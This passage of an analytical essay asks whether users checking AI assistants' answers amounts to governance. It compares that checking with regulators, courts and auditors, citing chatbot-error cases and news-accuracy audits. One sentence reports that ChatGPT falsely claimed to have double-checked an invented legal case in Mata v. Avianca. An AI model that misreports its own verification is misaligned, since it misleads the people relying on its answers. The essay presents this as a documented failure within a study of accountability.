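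Perhaps that is too strict, because it assumes one controller who does everything. Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, describes a view of regulation in which the state has no monopoly. On this view, knowledge is so scattered that nobody, including the government, knows enough to solve a complex problem alone, and power is spread among firms, professions, associations and technical committees. This fits the claim about checking rather well, because no regulator could read every answer an assistant gives, and the person who asked is often the only one who sees it.

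However, Black also worries about how far the word can stretch. Some writers say that markets, culture and technology "regulate", and at that point nearly all of social science is about regulation. Black warns that a narrow definition can stultify thought but a broad one can bring incoherence, and suggests two definitions that need no government:

- *The broader one.* Regulation is the intentional activity of trying to control, order or influence the behaviour of others.
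- *The stricter one.* The attempt must also be sustained and focused, follow defined standards or purposes, and aim at some broadly defined outcome.

The painkiller check meets neither of Black's two definitions, because the user wasn't trying to change anyone else's behaviour. The same would be true if ten million people checked their doses and none of them was trying to influence the company. Their checks might still affect the company, for example by leading some of them to switch to a competitor, but Black's definitions don't cover side effects.

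### Many centres of decision

A defender of the claim could answer that overall order sometimes emerges without anyone intending it. *Polycentric* governance is the usual name for arrangements with many centres of decision. McGinnis quotes the classic definition by Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, under which the centres are formally independent. One has to find out case by case whether they also act independently or form a system in which each depends on the others. McGinnis would leave order out of the definition because one can't presume an orderly outcome.

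Users who check AI answers in private are numerous and independent, but each decides only for themselves. If one user finds a mistake in an answer about a painkiller, the next person to ask about it doesn't find out. Private checking is therefore polycentric, if at all, only in the sense that many people each govern their own decisions.

Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), draws on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world. These studies challenge the presumption that governments always organise and protect shared resources better than the people who use them. So a lack of official authority doesn't disqualify users from governing something.

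Ostrom also reports laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. Letting them talk to one another reduced the overuse and left them better off as a group. People who question an assistant in private are similarly isolated and anonymous, and comparing answers on a forum gives them something like that conversation. The comparison is loose, because a fisherman who takes too much harms the others directly, while a user who keeps quiet about an error only fails to help them. Still, it suggests looking for governance mainly where users talk to each other rather than in private checks.

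### Answering for an error

Control and accountability are not the same. A company could quietly correct the dose without explaining anything to anyone. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as one form of control, in which an *actor* must answer to a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The relationship has seven parts:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
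2. The actor is obliged
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens developed the list for public bodies, but it carries over to companies easily enough.

The painkiller check satisfies almost none of this if the company is the actor and the user is the forum. The user did pass judgement by deciding that the answer was wrong, but the company had no obligation to explain it and faced no consequences. Asking the assistant why it answered eight wouldn't count as questioning the company, because the assistant would only generate another answer, which might include an invented reason.

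Bovens defines the last condition fairly broadly. Consequences only have to be possible, they can be as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone, but they can expose a failure so that parliament puts pressure on a minister. Publishing information is not enough, however, because there may be no particular person or body that examines it. A company could publish its error rates every month without having to explain them to anyone.

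### The same case with a report

Suppose the user also presses the assistant's report button and writes that the figure in the leaflet is six. The table repeats the tests for this case. In every row except the first, the party to be controlled is now the company.

| Test | Check only | Check and private report |
|---|---|---|
| Pyae: well-grounded belief | Met | Met |
| Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin: a standard | The user has one | The company may or may not adopt it |
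| Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin: information | Only the user has it | The company has it too |
| Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin: changed behaviour | Not met | Met only if the company acts |
| Black: intentional attempt to influence others | Not met | Met |
| Black: sustained, focused attempt | Not met | Not met by one report |
| Polycentric: centres that affect one another | Not met | Met only if others can use the report |
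| Bovens: duty to explain | Not met | Not met |
| Bovens: questions and judgement | Private judgement only | The user can ask, but may get no reply |
| Bovens: possible consequences | Not met | Not from the report alone |

The report meets Black's broader definition as soon as the user sends it, even if nobody opens it, because that definition includes attempts. Black concedes that the definition may be too broad, and it does seem too weak to support a claim about control. A patients' group that compared an assistant's doses with the official leaflets every week for a year and reported each mismatch would meet the stricter definition as well.

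This case meets the three-part test only if the company corrects the dose. The user and the company will then have together set a standard, gathered information and changed behaviour. Otherwise, the user has only supplied information.

Neither column includes a duty to explain, and more checking by users would not create one. The company could, since Bovens accepts obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, such as agreeing to an audit. Suppose the company promised to publicly answer every report of a wrong dose, and let an outside body order a correction if the answer was poor. A layperson's report would then start a process that meets all seven conditions, even if the layperson knew nothing about medicine beyond what the leaflet says.

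### Checks as fire alarms

The best case for calling users' checks governance comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, as it does in annual budget hearings. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. In the early 1980s it was common to think that Congress neglected its duty to oversee agencies because it seldom went looking for problems, but McCubbins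 and Schwartz argued that this view overlooked fire-alarm oversight.

The manual's example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals, and deaths among those waiting. Congress then investigated and passed legislation. It hadn't needed to monitor every waiting list because other people noticed and reported the problem.

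Users of AI assistants are well placed to do the same. They see answers that no inspector would sample, across every subject, and they do it without pay. A few alarms might also have a large effect. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe the argument that the prospect of an alarm can restrain officials, because they can't tell which decision will set one off. If so, a low rate of checking would not show that the checks have little effect.

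But someone has to respond to the alarm. In the congressional version, Congress builds the system and can act on the complaints it receives. A report button usually sends the complaint to the company that made the mistake, so the company being overseen decides whether there is a problem. This most weakens the deterrence argument, because a company has little to fear from complaints that only it sees.

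The people who raise alarms, whom Cameron and Gordon call *sentinels*, may also be biased. Drawing on work by Prendergast, Cameron and Gordon give the example of students who complain to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high. Suppose an AI assistant wrongly tells one person that they owe tax and another that they owe none. The first has a strong reason to check the answer and complain, while the second may gladly accept it and learn of the error only when the tax office writes. A company that relied on complaints alone would learn to avoid only the errors that users dislike.

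Sentinels can also raise false alarms. Cameron and Gordon cite research on American courts in which the higher court stops paying attention to a judge who dissents too readily. In their own analysis of elections, voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's warnings, but only if verifying them takes almost no effort. A photograph of the leaflet makes the painkiller report easy to verify. If somebody reports that an answer about contract law "seems wrong", the company still has to do most of the checking.

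### How often an alarm would ring

A rough calculation shows how few alarms to expect. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Suppose that 10,000 people see the same wrong dose, 1% of them check it, half of those who check spot the error, and 1% of those who spot it report it. Then 100 people check, 50 spot the error, and the expected number of reports is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

Each person has a 1 in 20,000 chance of sending a report. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 does so is

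1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 39%

So the company probably gets no report, even though 50 people know about the error. About 60,000 people would have to see the wrong dose for there to be a 95% chance of at least one report. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 39% |
| 4% check instead of 1% | 2 | 86% |
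| 10% of those who spot the error report it instead of 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 5% of those who check spot the error instead of half | 0.05 | 5% |

Reporting would probably take the least effort to improve. Quadrupling the rate of checking would require 300 more people to each read a leaflet, while raising the reporting rate to 10% would require four or five more people to press a button after they have already found an error. The last row is discouraging because it covers errors that laypeople are bad at spotting, such as an answer that overstates what a real source says. The company would receive hardly any reports of these errors and could wrongly conclude that its answers are accurate.

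One report may not be enough to persuade a company to investigate, either. If the company waits for five reports of the same error, the chance of getting them from 10,000 people is less than 1 in 5,000. A company might well want such a threshold to limit false alarms. Suppose the assistant also gives 990,000 right answers, people check 1% of those, 1% of the checkers wrongly conclude that the answer is wrong, and 1% of that group report it. On average, this would produce about one false report, compared with 0.5 true ones, so about two in three reports would be mistaken.

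The assumption that people act independently could be too pessimistic. If one of the 50 people who spotted the error posts about it and a newspaper reports it, thousands of others may check the same answer within a day.

The assumption that all 10,000 people see the same error may be too optimistic, because assistants write a new answer for each question. If each person got a different wrong answer, the expected number of reports would still be 0.5, but no error could be reported by more than one person. Five reports about the same painkiller would look like a pattern, whereas five on unrelated topics, such as a painkiller, a visa and a boiler, would look like isolated mistakes.

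Different wrong answers can have the same cause, though. If thousands of them rely on the same outdated leaflet, somebody who read all the reports together could find it. Many reports can therefore point to one cause even when each is about a different answer, but only if somebody sorts them. At present it is mostly the company that does this, since it holds the reports.

### Users who leave

Users might discipline companies without reporting anything, by cancelling their subscriptions when they catch an assistant in a mistake. A company that loses enough customers has to improve. Many people would call this market regulation. Black notes that the term is common, but that it makes no sense to call for the accountability of "the market" because there is nobody to call to account.

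Users can discipline a company by leaving only if they notice errors and have somewhere better to go. Suppose one assistant is wrong on 5% of questions and another on 3%. Each user asks 50 questions a month, checks two of the answers, and catches 80% of the errors in those two. A user of the worse assistant notices an error about once a year, and a user of the better one about once every 21 months. Nobody could reliably tell which assistant they had from errors noticed this rarely.

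Users' switching, taken together, would still give some indication of which assistant is worse. After a year, about 62% of the worse assistant's users would have noticed at least one error, compared with 44% of the better one's. If the two started with equal numbers of users and everyone who noticed an error switched, the worse assistant would lose more people than it gained. But many people would also leave the better assistant for the worse one, so the pressure to improve is much weaker than the number of departures suggests. If the two were equally bad, the departures would cancel out and neither company would have much reason to improve. A company also can't tell from a cancelled subscription whether the user left because of a wrong dose or the price.

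Evidence from schools partly supports the market argument. Bovens describes how inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online, where parents can compare them. There was little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So a few attentive users, or just the possibility of some, can be enough to change behaviour. But the parents had reports from professional inspectors who assessed schools in the same way, whereas private checks of AI answers leave no record for other customers to read.

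### Checks that help other people

When a check leads to a report, most of the benefit goes to people who did none of the work. Economists call something a *public good* if people can benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it, and they expect people to provide too little of it. Cameron and Gordon make the same point about voters who monitor politicians. These voters provide informed oversight for everyone, so others can free-ride on their effort, and few people may bother to do it.

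For AI answers, the problem is more serious for reports than for checks. The person who read the leaflet was protected from a wrong dose, so they had a good reason of their own to read it. Reporting it gains them nothing, because they already know the right dose. Suppose that writing the report takes two minutes, which are worth 50p, and has a 10% chance of getting the answer corrected, which would save later users £1,000 in total. The report is then worth £100 to other people and costs its writer 50p. A user who counted only their own costs and benefits would not send it. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

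People sometimes contribute even when they gain little themselves. Volunteers write corrections on X and answer strangers' legal questions on Reddit, and in Ostrom's experiments people cooperated more once they could talk to each other. Cameron and Gordon add that free-riding matters less when information costs almost nothing. A company could apply this by letting users report an error in one click, with the source they had just opened attached automatically. It could also tell users when their report led to a correction, so that they get some return on the two minutes they spent.

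### What the label does

There are some reasons to call this work governance. Checking takes time and skill, and the companies whose products depend on it do not see it. The label may encourage designers to make checking easier, as Pyae hopes.

But calling routine checking governance can also put responsibility on the wrong party. The usual term is *responsibilisation*, which means making individuals answerable for risks that an organisation or a government is better able to control. If users govern an assistant's answers, then a user who takes eight tablets has governed badly, and the company can point to its notice advising users to double-check. Yet the company chose the model, can measure how often it gets doses wrong, and earns money from it. In the example with 10,000 people, checking protects 50 of them, while correcting the answer would protect everyone who asks afterwards, including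 those who never check.

The burden would also fall unevenly, because checking takes more effort for a blind person using a screen reader, for someone who reads the leaflet's language poorly, and for anyone who doesn't know where to look.

A defender can rightly reply that Pyae asks more of companies, since showing sources and making corrections persist are both jobs for the developer. Nothing in Pyae's paper excuses a company for its errors. But the word "governance" can still have effects that Pyae didn't intend. Black argues that a concept is valuable for what it helps people think about, and that once people see something as an intentional attempt to control behaviour, many of them want it to be legitimate and accountable. It is reasonable to demand this of a regulator, but it would be odd to demand it of somebody reading the leaflet in a packet of painkillers.

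## User checking compared with regulators, courts and independent auditors

A user who finds a wrong answer can refuse to act on it but can't make the company correct it. Regulators and courts have powers that users lack, and independent auditors can test thousands of answers. But as of December 2026, none of them offers much to a layperson who believed a general assistant's wrong answer and lost money as a result.

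*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 questions with reference answers, drawn from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download and run got the rules for Guardian's Allowance wrong. The allowance is a weekly payment to people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to the model's answer, a carer qualifies only as the guardian of a child who has died, and receiving other benefits for the child rules the carer out.

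Suppose a grandmother in Leeds who is raising her grandson gets this answer. She may notice the first error because it is odd. The second sounds like many real benefit rules but is nearly the opposite of the truth, since a claimant normally has to qualify for Child Benefit as well. If she opens the gov.uk page, she will probably find both errors within five minutes. If she doesn't, she never applies, so she has no decision to appeal. The allowance is worth roughly £22 a week, and claims usually go back three months at most. If she learns the truth after two years, she has lost about £2,000.

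Majithia and colleagues call the harm from such answers "likely invisible". Most people use larger models than this one, and those may well get the question right. But when any model makes this kind of mistake, the person who loses money has little chance of finding out.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on chatbots. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. *Providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. *Deployers*, the organisations that use a system, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public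 on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July. It gave providers extra time to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That extension ended on 2 December, so the marking duty has applied to most of the assistants people use for only a few days.

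A company can meet all these duties and its chatbot can still give a wrong answer, because a label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. The grandmother already knew that she was asking an AI. The Act doesn't apply in Leeds, but if she lived in Dublin and asked about Ireland's similar payment, Article 50 would do little for her beyond stopping her from mistaking the chatbot for an official.

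Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to checking. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too readily, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Pyae describes users doing something similar, but the Act makes organisations responsible for appointing and equipping the overseer.

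The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so Article 14 would apply if an Irish official used AI to assess the grandmother's claim. It usually would not apply to a general chatbot that persuaded her not to claim, although the result for her would be the same as a refusal.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

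Britain has no equivalent law. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said at an event covered by Computer Weekly that British regulation consists of principles rather than detailed rules. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. But a wrong answer about a state benefit isn't obviously a misleading claim about the company's own product.

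The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies over claims they made about their chatbots. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025 the FTC finalised an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and that bars it from making such claims again without evidence. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low "severe hallucination rate" for its summaries of hospital records. The company denied wrongdoing.

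These actions work against a company that promises accuracy, but they are less effective when a company tells every user that its assistant makes mistakes, because that warning makes it harder to argue that the company deceived anyone.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. This could matter a great deal for medical answers, but it would not help somebody in the grandmother's position, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not benefits that somebody never claimed.

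Even for injuries, the directive may not cover a wrong answer, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. A chatbot's wrong dose resembles that advice, but it also comes from software that may have a fault, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

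### Two rulings on whether the reader should have checked

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could have found the error by clicking the link.

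Moffatt checked once, by phoning the airline to ask how big the discount would be. There is no evidence that the agent said anything about applying for it afterwards. Even an expert may not correct a customer's mistake if the customer asks only about something else.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, 15 months after the chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong answer.

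In the second case, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the US state of Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to AEI, ChatGPT's replies also included warnings that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period. ABA Journal reports that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it. The court also found that Walters had shown neither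 negligence nor "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and lost money, whereas Riehl didn't believe the answer he got about Walters, and Walters lost nothing. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own rules, which the airline was best placed to get right. The tribunal's ruling contains no mention of a warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

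Neither ruling settles the grandmother's case. She believed the answer, as Moffatt did, but it came from a general assistant describing someone else's rules, probably with a notice telling her to double-check. The consumer group Which? found a similar error when it tested AI tools. Microsoft's Copilot produced the false answer that travellers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. A traveller who relied on that answer would also find it harder to win than Moffatt did.

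To win on the same ground as Moffatt, the grandmother would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The developer would cite its notice to argue that she should have checked. The notice therefore leaves users in an awkward position, because a user who does check avoids the loss and has nothing to claim.

It is unclear how good that defence is. The law professor Eric Goldman (not the Goldman who wrote about novices and experts) thinks in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability for defamation, there is no point in bringing such cases. Walters had argued that they can't be enough, and his brief compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but" (reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation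 Suit*).

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. If Tedone is right, an assistant that improves would make fewer errors, but its company could face more liability for each one because believing the assistant would be more reasonable.

Courts can sometimes order a company to stop repeating a false statement. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received public money. Campact had a reputation to defend and could pay for lawyers. When an assistant gives wrong information about Guardian's Allowance, no named person or group suffers the same kind of harm, so it is hard to see who would ask for an injunction.

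### When courts punish people for not checking

Courts enforce checking most directly when someone cites cases that don't exist, but they penalize the user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a filing to a federal court in New York cited *Varghese*, the invented case that ChatGPT claimed in 2023 to have double-checked. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had kept defending the invented cases after the court questioned them.

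People without lawyers have made the same mistake, with very different results. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British tax tribunal found that nine decisions cited by a woman representing herself did not exist. It accepted that she had not known this and did not know how to check them on legal websites. She lost her appeal, but the tribunal didn't penalise her for the citations. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), an appeal court in Missouri found that only two of the 24 case citations in a self-represented man's brief appeared genuine. It ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs, although he blamed an online consultant he had hired.

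A court is unusually well placed to enforce checking. Everyone who files a document has to give their name, the opponent has a strong reason to look up each citation, and the judge can impose a penalty. This enforcement passes the three-part test for governance, but it governs only the user, since the company that made the assistant isn't a party to the case and doesn't have to change anything.

The penalties are also better suited to invented references, which may be getting rarer, than to overclaiming, where a real judgment is cited for an argument it doesn't support. A person without a lawyer would find overclaiming much harder to notice. A court would probably also be more forgiving of it, since lawyers often disagree about what a judgment means.

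### What auditors can see

Auditors have no power over a company, but they can see far more answers than a user or a judge. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 news questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added views to the broadcaster's reporting.

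| Share of answers with a significant issue | |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, though the 45% total is often quoted as if nearly half were false. Sourcing problems were the largest category, which includes missing sources and claims that the cited source doesn't support. Gemini raised the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants.

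The broadcasters had reasons to be strict, because assistants compete with them for readers and sometimes misreport their journalism. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. But the BBC did report an improvement in its own results, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

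No single user could have discovered these patterns. Suppose an assistant gets a particular question wrong 5% of the time. A user who asks once has a 95% chance of getting the right answer, and one who gets the wrong answer has no reason to think that other people were told something else. An auditor who asks every day for ten weeks will see at least one wrong answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95^70 ≈ 97%

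Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* used this method. The charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and compared the replies with answers it had written in advance. Many replies were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A user in Scotland who reads a fluent account of the English rule has no reason to be suspicious, but the auditors could detect the error by comparing the reply with their prepared answer.

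Sampling also shows which assistants make more errors, which a voter can't learn by asking one assistant one question. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven AI tools, done for a nonprofit before the November 2026 US elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

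NPR published these results on 2 November, the day before the election, too late for anyone who had already missed a deadline. The broadcasters' results took more than four months to appear. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters hoped to repeat the study on a rolling basis. But when the EBU called for enforceable accountability in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

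An audit also covers only the questions its makers thought of, and a different set of 30 questions could have given the broadcasters a very different total. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Majithia and colleagues' larger test covered 22,066 questions by having one AI model write the questions and reference answers and another judge the replies. Three people reviewed a sample of 100. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, and more will go out of date as the government changes its rules.

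An audit found the wrong answer about Guardian's Allowance. Journalists and officials can learn about the error from the audit, but the finding doesn't reach a carer who has already given up. OpenAI couldn't fully correct the error either, because other people run their own copies of that model.

### The four side by side

| | Users | Regulators | Courts | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any subject, but few answers | Whole products, but few rules on accuracy | Disputes that somebody brings | Chosen questions |
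| Speed | Minutes | Often years | Months to years | Weeks to months |
| Expertise | Usually none in the subject | Legal and technical | Legal, plus expert witnesses | Often high in the subject |
| View of patterns | Almost none | Potentially good, if companies must hand over records | Poor, one case at a time | Good for the questions they ask |
| Power to compel a fix | None | Strong where a rule applies | Strong over the parties | None, except through publicity |
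| Redress for the user | None, but can avoid the loss | Occasional refunds | Compensation | None |
| Who pays | The user, in time | Mostly taxpayers | The parties and taxpayers | Broadcasters, charities and other funders |
| Who answers for failure | Nobody, and the user bears the loss | Officials, to parliaments and courts | Judges, through appeals | Auditors, to funders and readers |

Users do badly on most rows, but they are the only ones who look at the answer before somebody acts on it. Five minutes on gov.uk would have helped the grandmother more than any later ruling or audit, but she could not tell from the answer that it was worth checking.

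Regulators have the greatest unused potential. A regulator could require a company to test its assistant on common questions about benefits, publish the results and correct the errors. This would combine an auditor's ability to see patterns of error with the power to compel a fix. No provision described here requires these steps for a general chatbot.

### How the institutions and the users depend on each other

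Courts can act only when somebody notices an error and has evidence of it. Moffatt noticed the error because the airline refused the refund, and he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without the screenshot, the tribunal would have had much less evidence, since assistants write a new answer each time and nobody can look up the old one. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but the authority doesn't see people's private conversations.

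Like other forms of fire-alarm oversight, complaints mostly reveal the errors that users dislike. People complain when they are refused something an answer promised them, as Moffatt was, but they give up quietly when an answer promises too little. A strong reason to have auditors is that they can find both kinds of error.

User checking depends in turn on formal rules. Companies tell users to open the sources, but 31% of answers in the broadcasters' study had significant sourcing problems. In many of those cases, a user who followed the advice would have found no source, or one that didn't support the claim. The EBU and BBC want assistants to show prominent links to the original reporting in an agreed format. The labels in Article 50 identify text as AI-made but don't show what it is based on.

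Users also need somewhere to send a complaint. EU data-protection law gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. Somebody who receives a wrong answer about a benefit has no equivalent right, and may never get a reply after pressing a report button. Air Canada did reply to Moffatt's complaint. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it refused the refund until the tribunal ordered it to pay.

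### The case against more formal oversight

Formal oversight is slow compared with how quickly AI changes. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Legislators rushed through a postponement so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies will have replaced their models several times by the end of 2027. A rule about a particular weakness, such as invented references, may take effect after that weakness has become rare and another has replaced it.

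A regulator's reach is also limited. It has authority in one country or bloc, but people can download an open model from anywhere. Even a well-funded regulator could examine only a tiny fraction of private conversations, and many people would not want it to see theirs.

Strict rules on accuracy could also make assistants less useful. The judge in *Walters* warned that if companies were liable for every mistake, however much care they took, they could not operate a model like ChatGPT. A company that faced a fine for each wrong answer about benefits might stop answering such questions. The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, thinks that no advice is better than bad advice on these subjects. That is true for somebody who then opens gov.uk or phones an adviser, but less clearly true for somebody who would do neither and would probably have received a correct answer from the assistant.

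The most serious objection is about who decides what is true. Questions about Guardian's Allowance have official answers, so a regulator could test assistants on them without much controversy. But another of the broadcasters' 30 questions was whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, and journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 40% of the answers. A government that could fine companies for wrong answers to such questions could use that power to protect itself, and companies might change their answers before it fined anyone.

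Rules about procedure avoid much of this danger. A regulator can require working links, published test results and a reply to each complaint without ruling on whether any answer is correct. In its case against DoNotPay, the FTC similarly asked whether the company had evidence for its claims and did not have to judge every piece of legal advice. Procedural rules would give the grandmother a link to the real rule on Guardian's Allowance and somewhere to complain, but they would not guarantee that the assistant's answer is right.
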